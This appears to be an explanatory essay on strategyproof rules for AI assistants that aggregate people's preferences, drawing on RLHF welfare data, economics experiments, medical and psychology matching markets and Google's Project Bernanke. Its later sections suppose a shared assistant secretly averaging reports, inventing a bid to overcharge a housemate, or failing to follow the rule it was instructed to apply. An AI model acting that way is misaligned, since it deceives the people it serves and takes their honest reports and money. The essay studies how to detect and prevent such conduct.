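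Real systems fall between sampling and always giving the top reply, depending on the penalty for moving away from the original model. Under the usual training objective, the ideal assistant multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model wrote two replies equally often and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, which gives a score gap of 0.41. The assistant gives the first reply 60 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns the lottery into a near-certain win for the top reply, and the proof that honesty is best no longer applies.

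The proof also requires users to ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw. If users hardly ever ask the assistant to choose between A and C, a rater who lies about that pair loses almost nothing and still lowers A's score relative to B.

### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much would be lost in practice by using random dictatorship, based on choices from four existing datasets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a charitable programme, chose who should receive donated food. In the third, from the online platform Moral Machine, people chose between two groups of characters in trolley problems. In the fourth, Community Alignment, people chose between replies from language models, and the analysis covered 2,387 of these annotators.

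The researchers estimated each person's weights from that person's choices and assumed that an assistant would face the same questions. The table gives the welfare figures from the paper's appendix. Random dictatorship, with each person equally likely to be picked, falls short of the best possible gain over coin flips. The loss is that shortfall as a share of the best possible gain. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20.

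| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare loss | How often the estimated weights predicted a person's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues call these losses limited, which is fair compared with a worst case that has no limit, but a quarter of the attainable benefit is still a lot for a developer to give up. As expected, the loss falls as agreement rises, though the evidence comes from only four datasets.

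If every question mattered equally and the majority always chose the option with higher total welfare, the loss would be one minus the margin, or 40 per cent on Community Alignment. The actual loss is lower because people agree more on the questions where more is at stake. A majority vote on each question would also be strategyproof, and it might do better. Its loss is twice the share of total stakes in questions where the majority chooses the option with lower total welfare. On Community Alignment, it would therefore beat random dictatorship if that share were below 13 per cent, but the paper doesn't report the share. However, a group that is always in the minority would never get its way under majority voting.

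The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. In a test on 200 annotators, the estimated weights predicted a person's other choices less accurately than a constant guess of 50 per cent (an average log loss of 1.005, against 0.693). Errors in estimating people's weights can look like disagreement between people, so the Moral Machine figure may be too high. The assumption that value is a weighted sum of the chosen features seems to matter less. When the researchers added squared features to allow for curved preferences, they found that ignoring the curvature reduced welfare by at most 4 per cent in any dataset.

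Separate estimates for each person also need a lot of data. Annotators in Community Alignment made 57 comparisons each on average, but for a group as large as theirs, the welfare guarantee of the pessimistic median would require well over five million labels from every person.

On the Community Alignment dataset, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare each left some annotators worse off than coin flips would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a designer can prevent this by setting a minimum for everyone's welfare and giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, though this lowers average welfare. They don't claim that the method is strategyproof, and people could have a reason to overstate how badly an assistant treats them.

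### Honest ratings or strategic ones?

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their rules to choices that people had already made and treated every choice as honest. Nobody could have adapted their answers to those rules, so the percentages measure how much welfare is lost under random dictatorship when everyone is honest anyway. They don't measure how much welfare it would save by removing a reason to lie. A method that does better on these data might do worse once raters understood it.

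Most of the participants also had little to gain from answering dishonestly, because Moral Machine's visitors were judging imaginary accidents. The people involved with 412 Food Rescue had more of a stake in who received food, but we can't tell from their answers alone whether they were honest.

Factors other than strategy can also distort labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters may be inattentive or ideologically motivated, and that a platform's contracts influence who becomes a rater. It can be impossible to tell from a label alone whether a rater who marked the worse reply as better was careless or strategic.

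Raters' beliefs about the system can also change their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which showing raters a single video of an AI agent's behavior significantly shifted their preferences. The paper suggests giving raters regular updates as the agent learns, and says this may also show them how their labels influence it. Such updates could make honest raters more accurate, but strategic raters would also learn from them which labels to falsify.

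## Laboratory experiments: do people report honestly?

Laboratory experiments can test the theory directly, because the experimenter knows what an honest report would be. Theory predicts that people will reveal little to an uncommitted listener, or nothing if their interests differ enough from the listener's, and that everyone will be honest under a strategyproof rule. In experiments, participants reveal more than predicted to an uncommitted listener and are less honest than predicted under strategyproof rules.

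### Talking to a listener who is free to choose

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's model at the University of California, Los Angeles, mostly on undergraduates. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants. In each round, a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the speaker, who then sent a number to a listener. The listener then chose a whole number from 1 to 9.

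Listeners earned most by matching the secret number. Speakers earned most when the listener's choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed amount, d, which both players knew. Either player lost 10 of a possible 110 points for missing their target by 1, and 70 for missing it by 4. Average earnings per session ranged from about $10 to $32, on top of a $5 fee. No two people were paired twice, so nobody could build a reputation.

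The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship between two quantities, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| d | Correlation of secret number and message (predicted, observed) | Correlation of secret number and choice (predicted, observed) | Listener's average points (predicted, observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110.0, 101.8 |
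| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.21 | 71.6, 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, less information got through as interests diverged. But for the three larger values of d, the messages revealed more than they would in equilibrium, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. When d is 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, yet the messages were still related to the truth.

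That doesn't mean that people were honest. Cai and Wang report how often speakers sent each message for each secret number when d was 4, which gives these rates:

| Secret number | Messages sent | Share that were true | Share that said 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 122 | 17% | 48% |
| 5 | 118 | 19% | 61% |
| 7 | 113 | 12% | 73% |
| 9 | 112 | 83% | 83% |

Speakers who saw a 9 had no room to exaggerate. Of the 468 messages sent by speakers who saw a lower number, only 77 (16 per cent) were true. If speakers had picked their messages at random, 20 per cent would have been true. Speakers could ask the computer to pick at random from a set of numbers, so some of the false messages were due to chance. The messages were informative because many people exaggerated by a limited amount. For example, 30 per cent of those who saw a 1 said 5, exactly four more, which is what a speaker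 should say if they expect the listener to believe them.

Listeners didn't benefit. They averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged about 72 if they had ignored every message and chosen 5. The messages were still informative. Based on the counts for each message, a listener who chose 2 after hearing 1, 3 after hearing 3 or 5, 4 after hearing 7, and 6 after hearing 9 would have averaged 77.5. An assistant that had watched many people talk could learn corrections like these much more easily than a participant who meets strangers for 20 or 30 rounds, but the corrections would probably stop working once people expected them.

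Cai and Wang could place about three quarters of their participants in a simple hierarchy. Speakers at the bottom always tell the truth, and listeners there always believe them. One step up, speakers expect to be believed, so they name the number they want the listener to choose, while listeners expect this and subtract d. Participants in a session of 31 rounds showed no clear sign of learning to play the equilibrium. Overcommunication also persisted when mistakes cost less and when speakers had only a noisy signal of the secret number. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar behaviour in Taiwan, although people came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three secret numbers.

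Other experiments have had similar results. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* cites a review by Blume and colleagues, which found over 25 years of work that people convey less information as their interests diverge, but with little or no sign of the intervals that the theory predicts. Speakers mostly add something to the true value. If housemates were setting a thermostat, one who likes 24 would claim to like 27, whereas the theory predicts a vaguer answer such as "warmer".

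Lafky, Lai and Lim designed an experiment to separate a preference for honesty from strategic thinking, and found that most truthful behaviour was also the best response to what people believed about one another. This suggests that people tell the truth more for strategic reasons than on principle, so an assistant may not be able to rely on their honesty, which could disappear when the stakes or those beliefs change.

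### When the speaker is bound

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied commitment directly, but they bound the speaker. Their framework predicts that commitment has opposite effects when messages can be false and when the listener can verify them.

For example, a listener wants to guess the colour of a ball that is red one time in three and blue otherwise. The speaker sees the ball and always wants the guess to be red. If she can lie and nothing binds her, she will always say "red" and the listener will learn nothing. Commitment can make her messages more informative. Suppose she binds herself in advance to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. Half of her "red" messages are then true, which is just enough to make guessing red worthwhile.

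Now suppose she can't lie but may keep quiet. Without commitment, she will show every red ball, so the listener can infer from silence that the ball is blue and always learns the colour. With commitment, she can promise to keep quiet about every red ball and half of the blue ones. When she is silent, the ball is then red half the time, so the listener learns less than without commitment.

In slides presented while the work was under way, Frechette (2017) reports that participants behaved in line with this. Speakers worked out how to use their commitment, and listeners worked out how to respond to it. Binding the speaker made messages more informative when she could lie and less informative when she couldn't. However, messages conveyed less than predicted when she could lie and more than predicted when she couldn't. Both departures would be expected if some bound speakers acted as though they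 were still free.

An assistant that commits to an aggregation rule is a bound listener, so these results apply only partly. They suggest that ordinary people can understand what it means for someone to be bound in advance and can adjust to it, but that some won't fully understand it. A housemate who treats a bound assistant as if it could still use its judgement may keep exaggerating, even under a rule that makes exaggeration useless.

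### Averages, trimmed averages and medians

Committees that average their members' scores often discard the highest and lowest first, to stop people from manipulating the result. This method is a compromise between the average and the median, since discarding scores from both ends until one is left gives the median.

Dropping only the most extreme reports before averaging doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five people share the thermostat, and the assistant drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three. If their ideals are 14, 18, 21, 24 and 27 and everyone is honest, it sets 21. The person who likes 27 gains nothing by claiming 30, because the assistant drops their report either way. But if the person who likes 24 claims 30, the assistant drops that report and counts the 27 instead. The temperature rises to 22, one degree closer to that person's ideal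 of 24.

When everyone plays strategically, people still report extreme values under a trimmed average. Suppose the ideals are 12, 14, 26, 28 and 29. Under a plain average, two people report 10 and three report 30, so the outcome is 22. Dropping one report at each end raises it to 23.3. The median of the honest reports is 26. Trimming therefore moves the outcome towards the median but doesn't make anyone more honest, unless the assistant trims so much that only the median is left.

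In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (2019), Louis, Núñez and Xefteris derived this pattern in theory and then found it in the laboratory. Participants kept polarising their reports at all but the most extreme levels of trimming, and outcomes moved closer to the median participant's ideal. In the published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), they add that trimming promotes efficiency, measured by average payoffs. A designer who trims to stop people lying may therefore get better outcomes but not honest reports.

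In another laboratory comparison, published in 2021, Clemens Puppe and Jana Rollmann found significantly more sincere votes under the median than under the average. So people do respond to a rule that makes honesty safe, but the median gives them only a weak reason to be honest. In the thermostat example, the person who likes 27 loses nothing by claiming 30, and a participant who tries such a lie a few times won't see it hurt them.

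### Pivot payments

Experiments with pivot payments show that such weak incentives can fail to produce honest reports. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, gave participants positive or negative values for a proposed project and asked them to report these values under the pivot rule. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, calls this experiment the first well-controlled laboratory test of the rule. Only 10 per cent of the reports were honest, and 13 of the 20 participants never reported their true value. Attiyeh and colleagues concluded that the rule didn't deserve further practical consideration.

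Perhaps people didn't understand what the rule did. Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori repeated the test in 2001 and gave some participants a table of what they would earn for each combination of reports. According to Healy, honesty rose to 47 per cent. Soyama and Mori (2007), in *Changes in the Decision Environment and Individual Strategy Choice under the Pivotal Mechanism*, used a smaller game with two decision makers and three possible reports. They found that showing people a detailed payoff table greatly increased honesty, while having them practise the payoff calculations beforehand hardly helped.

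Soyama and Mori also found that some participants mistakenly did not account for the pivot payment and chose the report that would have been best without it. Fewer people did this when the experimenters changed the cost of the project so that the mistake risked a larger loss relative to reporting honestly.

Even someone who understands the payments may see no reason to be honest. In the cottage example, any claim above €5 got Ben the same result as his honest claim of €20, and he would notice a difference only if the others' reports changed.

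*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) tested whether this matters by comparing two strategyproof rules. *Secure Implementation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2007) gives the details. The 80 participants, half at Tokyo Metropolitan University and half at Purdue University, each used one rule for eight or ten rounds, with a new partner each round. They chose from 25 numbers and saw only a table of payoffs, not a description of the rule. This was meant to give the rules the best chance of working.

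A project was worth 8 to one member of each pair and −6 to the other, so it should have gone ahead. Under the pivot rule, both members reported honestly or made a strictly equivalent report in 90 of 180 cases. In 60 of the other 90, the project still went ahead. In the remaining 30, the pair wrongly rejected it.

The other rule resembles the thermostat with payments. Two people had ideals of 12 and 17 on a scale, and the outcome was the average of their reports. Each person's loss was the squared distance between the outcome and their ideal, and the payments made each bear the other's reported loss as well as their own. Before rounding, a person who misreports their ideal by r units loses r²/2, whatever the other reports. Both people reported honestly in 146 of 180 cases, or 81 per cent, and no other combination of reports came up more than three times.

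| Experiment | Rule | What participants saw | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Pivot payments, yes or no to a project | The rule | 10% of reports |
| Kawagoe and Mori | The same | The rule and a payoff table | 47% of reports |
| Cason and colleagues | The same | A payoff table only | 50% of pairs |
| Cason and colleagues | Average with payments | A payoff table only | 81% of pairs |

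The rates for pairs understate how honest individuals were. If both members of a pair were equally likely to be honest and decided independently, a rate of 50 per cent for pairs would mean that about 71 per cent of individuals were honest, and a rate of 81 per cent would mean that 90 per cent were.

Saijo and Yamato attribute the difference to the number of equilibria. Under the pivot rule, about half of the possible combinations of reports were equilibria, including many in which the pair rejected a project it should have accepted. The average with payments had only one equilibrium, in which both people reported honestly. They call a rule *secure* if it is strategyproof and all of its equilibria give the intended outcome. They note that the median rule for single-peaked preferences isn't secure.

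The experiment can't show that the number of equilibria caused the difference in results. The second rule also punished large lies more heavily, and its participants were choosing a quantity, where a compromise is natural, instead of accepting or rejecting a project. The pivot rule also gave participants another reason to drift away from honesty. When both people were honest, the one who wanted the project gained 8 but paid 6, which went to neither of them, and the other lost 6, so together they ended up 4 worse off than if they had rejected the project.

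Healy's experiment compared five ways of funding a shared good, including a VCG rule that let people choose how much to provide. Half of the decisions under this rule were honest. The rest clustered around other reports that would have earned the person just as much, given what the others were doing. The best predictor of behaviour was a model in which people respond to the average of what others did over the last few rounds. People who behave like this will avoid lies that reduce their earnings but have no reason to avoid other lies. Even so, the VCG rule was the most efficient of the five.

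For the thermostat, this favours payments over the plain median for learning people's true ideals. With three people and squared losses, misreporting one's ideal by r degrees costs r²/3 euros under the VCG payments described earlier, whatever the others report. A one-degree lie costs only 33 cents, but under the median even larger lies often cost nothing.

### Making honesty easy to see

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). Honesty is *obviously* best if, when a person first has to choose between staying honest and doing something else, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of the alternative. The person then doesn't need to think through what the others might do case by case.

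Auctions show the difference. Suppose a painting is worth €20 to a bidder. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an honest bid of €20 may lose and bring nothing, while a bid of €25 may win at a price of €5. The bidder has to work out that €20 would also have won at that price. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, they can stay in until €20 and then leave. Leaving earlier brings nothing, and staying until €20 can't bring less. Staying beyond €20 can only lose them money.

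The sealed and rising auctions should give the same result, but they didn't in experiments by John Kagel and colleagues in 1987. People rarely bid their true value in the sealed auction, but dropped out close to it in the rising auction. In Li's own experiments, people also played more honestly in the obviously strategyproof versions. In one experiment, the obviously strategyproof version had people take turns choosing from the remaining prizes. In the other version, they submitted rankings and a computer used the rankings to make these choices for them.

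The median thermostat has no obviously strategyproof version, however the assistant words or orders its questions. Suppose the first person whose answer could affect the outcome likes 24. If the other two both like 10, the temperature will be 10 even if this person is honest. If the other two both like 24, it will be 24 even if this person lies. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying. The same argument applies to the cottage whenever the others' claims can be large enough to decide the outcome either way. Unlike a bidder who has left an auction, a housemate is still affected by what the others do next.

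Random dictatorship passes the test easily if the assistant draws a name first and then asks only that person what they want. It loses too much welfare to be a good way to set the thermostat, but it may suit minor choices such as what music to play.

Li also proved that a rule has an obviously strategyproof version exactly when a planner can carry it out even if each participant can hold the planner only to promises they can check from their own dealings with it. A housemate who sees only their own conversation with the assistant can't tell whether it took the median. For most shared decisions, then, people need some assurance from outside that conversation, such as seeing everyone's reports afterwards.

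Even when the rule is fixed, the assistant can change how it describes it. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas proposed the *menu description*, which tells a person how the others' reports determine the outcomes available to them, and then that they will get their favourite of these. Every strategyproof rule has such a description. If two housemates report 18 and 21, the assistant can tell the third that they may have any temperature from 18 to 21, and that it will set whichever is closest to their ideal. It can tell Ben that cottage X is free and cottage Y costs €5. These descriptions make it easy to see why lying is pointless.

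With three people, a menu with the actual figures reveals the other two housemates' reports, because those reports are its two ends. The assistant can avoid this by explaining the principle without the numbers. It also has to keep the menu from anyone who might still change their report in response.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Thomas and Guy Ishai later tested descriptions of a rule for matching students to schools. Many participants learned to calculate the rule's outcomes but still didn't understand that honesty was safe. Practice calculations had also hardly helped in Soyama and Mori's experiment. Participants understood that honesty was safe significantly better from a description based on menus than from the alternatives. The menu description changed behaviour only a little on average, although participants who understood this very well were honest at very high rates. Publishing a rule and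 clearly explaining how it works may therefore not be enough, and an assistant could check whether users understand why they needn't exaggerate.

### Comparing talk with commitment

Talk and commitment differ less in experiments than in theory. When interests are far apart, theory predicts that messages will be uninformative and that reports under a strategyproof rule will be completely honest. The messages in Cai and Wang's experiment were informative even when d was 4, and honesty under strategyproof rules with payments ranged from 10 per cent of reports to 81 per cent of pairs. These figures measure different things, so we can't say by what fraction the difference shrinks.

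The difference in outcomes may be more lasting. Cai and Wang's listeners had to guess how much each speaker was exaggerating, and at d = 4 they did worse than if they had heard nothing. Under the pivot rule, half of the pairs in Cason and colleagues' experiment included at least one false report, but five pairs in six still made the right decision. Many of the lies people tell under a strategyproof rule don't change the outcome, since a lie that does usually leaves the liar worse off. This helps less if the assistant also has to learn from the reports, because harmless lies still distort the record.

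None of these experiments directly compares a binding rule with a free decision-maker. Louis and colleagues and Cason and colleagues compared only rules that bind the outcome, while Cai and Wang's listeners were always free and Fréchette and colleagues bound only the speaker. The speakers in the talk experiments also knew a fact that mattered to the listener, whereas housemates each know only their own taste. A direct test would assign three people ideal temperatures, reduce each person's pay by the squared distance between their ideal and the outcome, and vary only whether the assistant must use the median of their reports or may set whatever temperature it thinks best. In theory, the free assistant loses less welfare on average if people play one of the informative talk equilibria. Since people in talk experiments rarely play such equilibria, which assistant would do better is an open question.

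## Field records of people and operators under strategyproof rules

Participants in laboratory experiments usually play for small sums and have little time to understand the rule. People applying for medical training or a graduate degree have weeks to understand it, plenty of advice and a career at stake. If they still misreport under a strategyproof rule, low stakes can't fully explain misreporting in the laboratory. Deployed systems can also show whether operators stick to a rule when they would gain from breaking it.

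### Why applicants have no reason to misreport

The best field evidence on honesty comes from *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants and programmes rank each other. A computer then sends each applicant to their first choice. Each programme provisionally holds its favourite applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who move on to their next choice. A programme drops someone it was holding if it prefers a newcomer. The process ends when no rejected applicant has another programme to try.

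Because every acceptance is provisional until the end, applicants lose nothing by ranking an ambitious programme first. If it rejects them, their second choice considers them exactly as if they had ranked it first. The rule is therefore strategyproof for applicants, though not for programmes.

The body that matches American medical students with hospital training posts uses a version adapted for couples and other complications. This version isn't quite strategyproof, but in simulations covering five years, at most nine of the more than 20,000 applicants each year could have gained by misreporting.

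### American medical students

In 2012, Rees-Jones surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the results (*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, 2016 draft of an article published in 2018). The match's organizers had told students on its website that ranking honestly was safe, and many schools also gave advice.

Seventeen per cent said their list wasn't in their true order of preference. Five per cent said they had chosen it strategically, two students said they had made a mistake, and 11 per cent gave another reason, often a partner or a location. Some of this last group may have thought "preferences" meant only their views of the programmes. The 5 per cent who reported choosing strategically are clearer evidence that some students misunderstood the rule.

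To check these answers, Rees-Jones also asked the students how happy and satisfied they expected to be at each of their top four choices. These predictions matched the submitted rankings less closely among students who said they had misreported, as expected if those students were telling the truth. But people who volunteer for a survey may be unusually honest, and some students may have hidden a strategy that everyone had advised against.

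### Israeli psychology applicants

In the Israeli match for graduate degrees in psychology, researchers can identify some misreports from the rankings alone. Several programmes offer places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately, so someone can rank programme A with a scholarship first, programme B second and programme A without a scholarship third. The scholarships are prestigious and have no conditions, and only the organisers and researchers see the rankings. An applicant who ranks a place without a scholarship above the same place with one is therefore almost certainly misreporting, as is an applicant who ranks only the place without one.

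Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, looked for such lists in the 2014 and 2015 matches. Two of the three had proposed the new system, and applicants received emails saying that misreporting could only hurt them. Of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place at a programme with scholarships, 137 (19.5 per cent) contained one of these misreports. That is just over 7 per cent of all lists, but the researchers had no way to detect this kind of misreport in most lists.

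Among 289 lists with several programmes that offered a scholarship, 24 ranked a place with the scholarship above one without it at one programme but not at another. Some applicants may have disliked scholarships in general, but that can't explain these 24 lists, because the dislike should apply at every programme.

Few applicants lost a scholarship by misreporting. Hassidim and colleagues reran the match with corrected lists for 130 misreporting applicants, leaving out earlier lists from people who applied twice. Three people gained a scholarship when each scholarship place was moved just above the unfunded one, and ten did when it was moved to the top of the list. The smallest scholarships were worth about $2,000 a year and the largest for a master's degree about $23,000, so a few applicants made an expensive mistake. For most of the others, misreporting changed nothing they could notice,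 as with many lies under the median thermostat. But anyone who took the lists literally would wrongly conclude that many applicants preferred to pay their own way.

A telephone survey after the 2015 match reached 53 of the people whose lists contained a visible misreport, and only 29 of them admitted it. Rees-Jones's figures may therefore also be too low. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2020), the published version of the Israeli study, also cites survey evidence of other kinds of misreporting. According to *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), a post on a market design blog, researchers have since found systematic misreporting in other matching markets.

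### People don't ask for what they think they can't get

In both countries, weaker candidates were more likely to misreport. In Israel, applicants whom no programme had ranked were more than twice as likely as the others to misreport. When asked why, people most often said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve them.

Low academic ability and low expectations usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one leads people to misreport their preferences. Hassidim and colleagues separated them with data from Shengwu Li's experiment, in which participants ranked cash prizes. Before each round, a computer gave every participant a random priority score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores got their pick of the prizes first. Everyone should have ranked the prizes from largest to smallest, whatever their score. But 29 per cent of the lists were in a different order.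 A misreport cost 21 cents on average, when participants earned about 64 cents a round. People were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport with the lowest score than with the highest. Since the scores were random, low expectations must have caused this difference.

This could happen with a shared assistant too. The person who likes 27 °C may think the others will never agree to it and report 24. If the others like 18 and 21, this makes no difference. But if they like 21 and 30, the temperature is set to 24, when an honest report would have set it to 27. So besides telling people that exaggeration is pointless, an assistant should tell them that asking for an unpopular setting can't count against them.

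In other ways, a household differs from a matching market. Nobody rejects a housemate as unqualified, so the fear of rejection should be weaker. Each applicant gets their own place and has little reason to care where the others go, whereas housemates all live with the same temperature, so one person's mistake affects everyone. Housemates also decide together repeatedly, while most applicants go through a match once or twice. Housemates may not learn much from repetition, though, because a harmless lie has no consequences to learn from.

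The organisations that run these matches have little to gain by secretly changing the result, while a company that runs an auction and keeps a share of the price has much more to gain.

### Google's display-advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page, its publisher can auction the advertising space while the page loads. Google has a role in every part of this market. It runs AdX, a large exchange where these auctions take place, supplies the software that publishers use to offer their space, and bids through Google Ads on behalf of advertisers, many of them small.

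Until September 2019, AdX used a second-price auction, in which the winner paid the second-highest bid or the publisher's minimum, whichever was higher. Bidders can safely bid honestly in such an auction only if nobody changes their bids before the auction runs.

From December 2013, Google altered some advertisers' bids through a programme called Project Bernanke. The most detailed public account is a New York federal judge's opinion in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (Castel, 2025), which draws mainly on reports by experts for the two sides. One of Google's own experts said that the programme lowered advertisers' bids for some spaces and used the savings to bid more for others. About half of the space on AdX had been going unsold. According to an advertiser's expert, Google found that Google Ads' share of auctions won rose from 34 to 41 per cent.

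The lawsuit by Texas and other states goes further. It alleges, Ad Tech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* reports, that Google dropped second-highest bids without telling publishers, and that this could cut a publisher's revenue by more than 40 per cent. Suppose, in a simplified version of the alleged scheme that leaves out Google's fee, that two Google Ads customers bid €10 and €8 for a space with a minimum price of €3. The publisher should get €8. If Google withholds the second bid, the publisher gets €3, while the winner still pays €8. Google can then put €1 of the €5 it has saved towards another space, where the publisher wants at least €6 and the best bid is €5. The second publisher sells a space that would have stayed empty, with money that should have gone to the first.

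The public learned of the programme by accident in April 2021, after it had been running for more than seven years. Google failed to black out the programme's name in a court filing, which *The Wall Street Journal* then reported, according to PYMNTS's *Google's "Project Bernanke," Which Used Outsider Data To Boots Own Ads*.

### What the courts have decided

In 2025 a federal court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' advertising software and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains that the court rejected the government's claim about a third market, for networks serving advertisers. In September 2026 the court ordered Google to make its tools work with rivals' tools but declined to break up the business.

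Google can't contest many of these findings again in the New York cases. PPC Land's *court clears path for private damages in google ad tech cases* lists several practices this covers, including the tying and a later rule that stopped publishers from charging Google more than its competitors, but it doesn't list Bernanke.

A Californian lawyer who had spent $487.78 on Google advertisements over three months in 2016 brought the New York case about Bernanke, and wanted to sue on behalf of all Google Ads customers. His expert estimated that Bernanke had raised prices by 4.5 per cent for advertisers who paid per click. In December 2025 Castel refused to let the lawyer represent the others. The programme's effect on prices had varied widely between advertisers, about 59 per cent of the proposed group hadn't used Google Ads while Bernanke was running, and the expert hadn't shown how changes to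 bids on AdX would raise prices elsewhere. Castel wrote, citing the same expert, that Google "secretly manipulated advertisers' bids", but he ruled only on whether the advertisers could sue as a group, not on whether Bernanke was legal or harmful.

Publishers' claims have advanced further. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reports that Castel has allowed claims by about 5,000 publishers, *USA Today* and the *Daily Mail* to go to jury trials, but hasn't set a date.

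| Claim | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google illegally monopolised two markets and tied its products together | The Virginia court found this in 2025 |
| Bernanke lowered some bids and used the savings to raise others | Google's own expert says so |
| Bernanke could cut a publisher's revenue by upwards of 40 per cent | The states allege this |
| Bernanke raised advertisers' prices by about 4.5 per cent | An advertiser's expert estimates this, and Google's experts dispute his method |
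| Google owes publishers damages for its conduct on AdX | Juries have yet to decide |

### Why honest people are the ones exposed

Someone who bids honestly in a second-price auction tells the operator the most they would pay. Suppose a bidder values a painting at €20 and their only rival bids €5. If the bidder is honest and the operator follows the rule, the bidder pays €5 and gains €15. If the operator invents another bid of €19, the bidder pays €19 and gains €1. A suspicious bidder who offered €12 would also have beaten the rival, and no invented bid could have made them pay more than €12.

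People reveal their preferences under a strategyproof rule because the operator promises not to use that information against them. When the operator secretly breaks that promise, the people who believed it lose the most. If the operator had openly announced a first-price rule, where winners pay their own bids, everyone would have bid less than the item was worth to them.

The same is true of the median thermostat. If the assistant secretly averages the reports, the person who likes 27 does better by claiming 30 than by being honest. Once people suspect the assistant of averaging, they have a reason to exaggerate even if it is using the median.

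The advertisers' position under Bernanke is less clear than in the painting example, because Google was both bidding for them and running the auction. In April 2016, Google changed the programme for customers who used its automatic bidding tools, so that winners paid only the lowest amount that would have won. Google's expert said this made honest bidding best for those customers, which suggests that it hadn't always been best before. Operators of the auctions described earlier, for influence over an assistant's replies, would face similar temptations.

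### Rules that an operator has no reason to break

In *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li asked which rules an operator will follow when nobody can see everything it does. In their model, a seller communicates privately with each bidder. Bidders see their own messages, whether they won and what they paid. A departure from the rule is *safe* if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the announced rule with some other set of bids. A rule is *credible* if the seller can't gain from any safe departure.

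A sealed second-price auction fails this test. The bidder who pays €19 for the painting sees what they would have seen if a real rival had bid €19. In the alleged Bernanke scheme, the publisher that gets €3 sees what it would have seen with only one bidder. A sealed first-price auction passes, because the winner knows their own bid and would notice being charged any other price, but it gives bidders a reason to bid less than the painting is worth to them.

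An auction with a rising price can be both credible and strategyproof. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €20, the price starts at €10, and the last rival leaves at €12. The seller could pretend that someone was still bidding and push the price to €14. But the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from €12 to €20, so one time in four they would leave before the price reached €14. The seller would earn €10.50 on average instead of a certain €12. The starting price matters because, if it were zero and the last rival left at €5, the seller would gain by pretending until the price reached €10.

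Akbarpour and Li proved that, under standard assumptions, an auction that maximises the seller's revenue can't be credible, strategyproof and limited to a single round of bids at the same time, though it can have any two of these properties. A credible auction with a single round must be first-price, and a credible auction that is also strategyproof must have a rising price.

Pivot payments for a shared decision fail in the same way as the sealed second-price auction. Cara should pay €10 for cottage Y, but the assistant could charge her €24 by falsely saying that Ann had reported a value of €44 for cottage X.

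A housemate acting alone also can't check whether the thermostat is set to the median, because with three people any temperature would be the median if the other two had both reported it. Two housemates who compare their reports can detect some violations. If they reported 18 and 21, the median must lie between those numbers, so they know that a setting of 22 breaks the rule.

### Ways to check that the announced rule ran

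Anyone with the skill can inspect published code for mistakes and hidden exceptions. But publishing the code doesn't show that the assistant ran this version, or that it used every report and invented none. If the assistant also publishes the reports, people can check that theirs is there and work out the median themselves. This is practical for a thermostat, but much less so when the reports concern people's health, money or politics. If the assistant is a language model that is only instructed to apply the rule, publishing the instructions doesn't guarantee that it will follow them.

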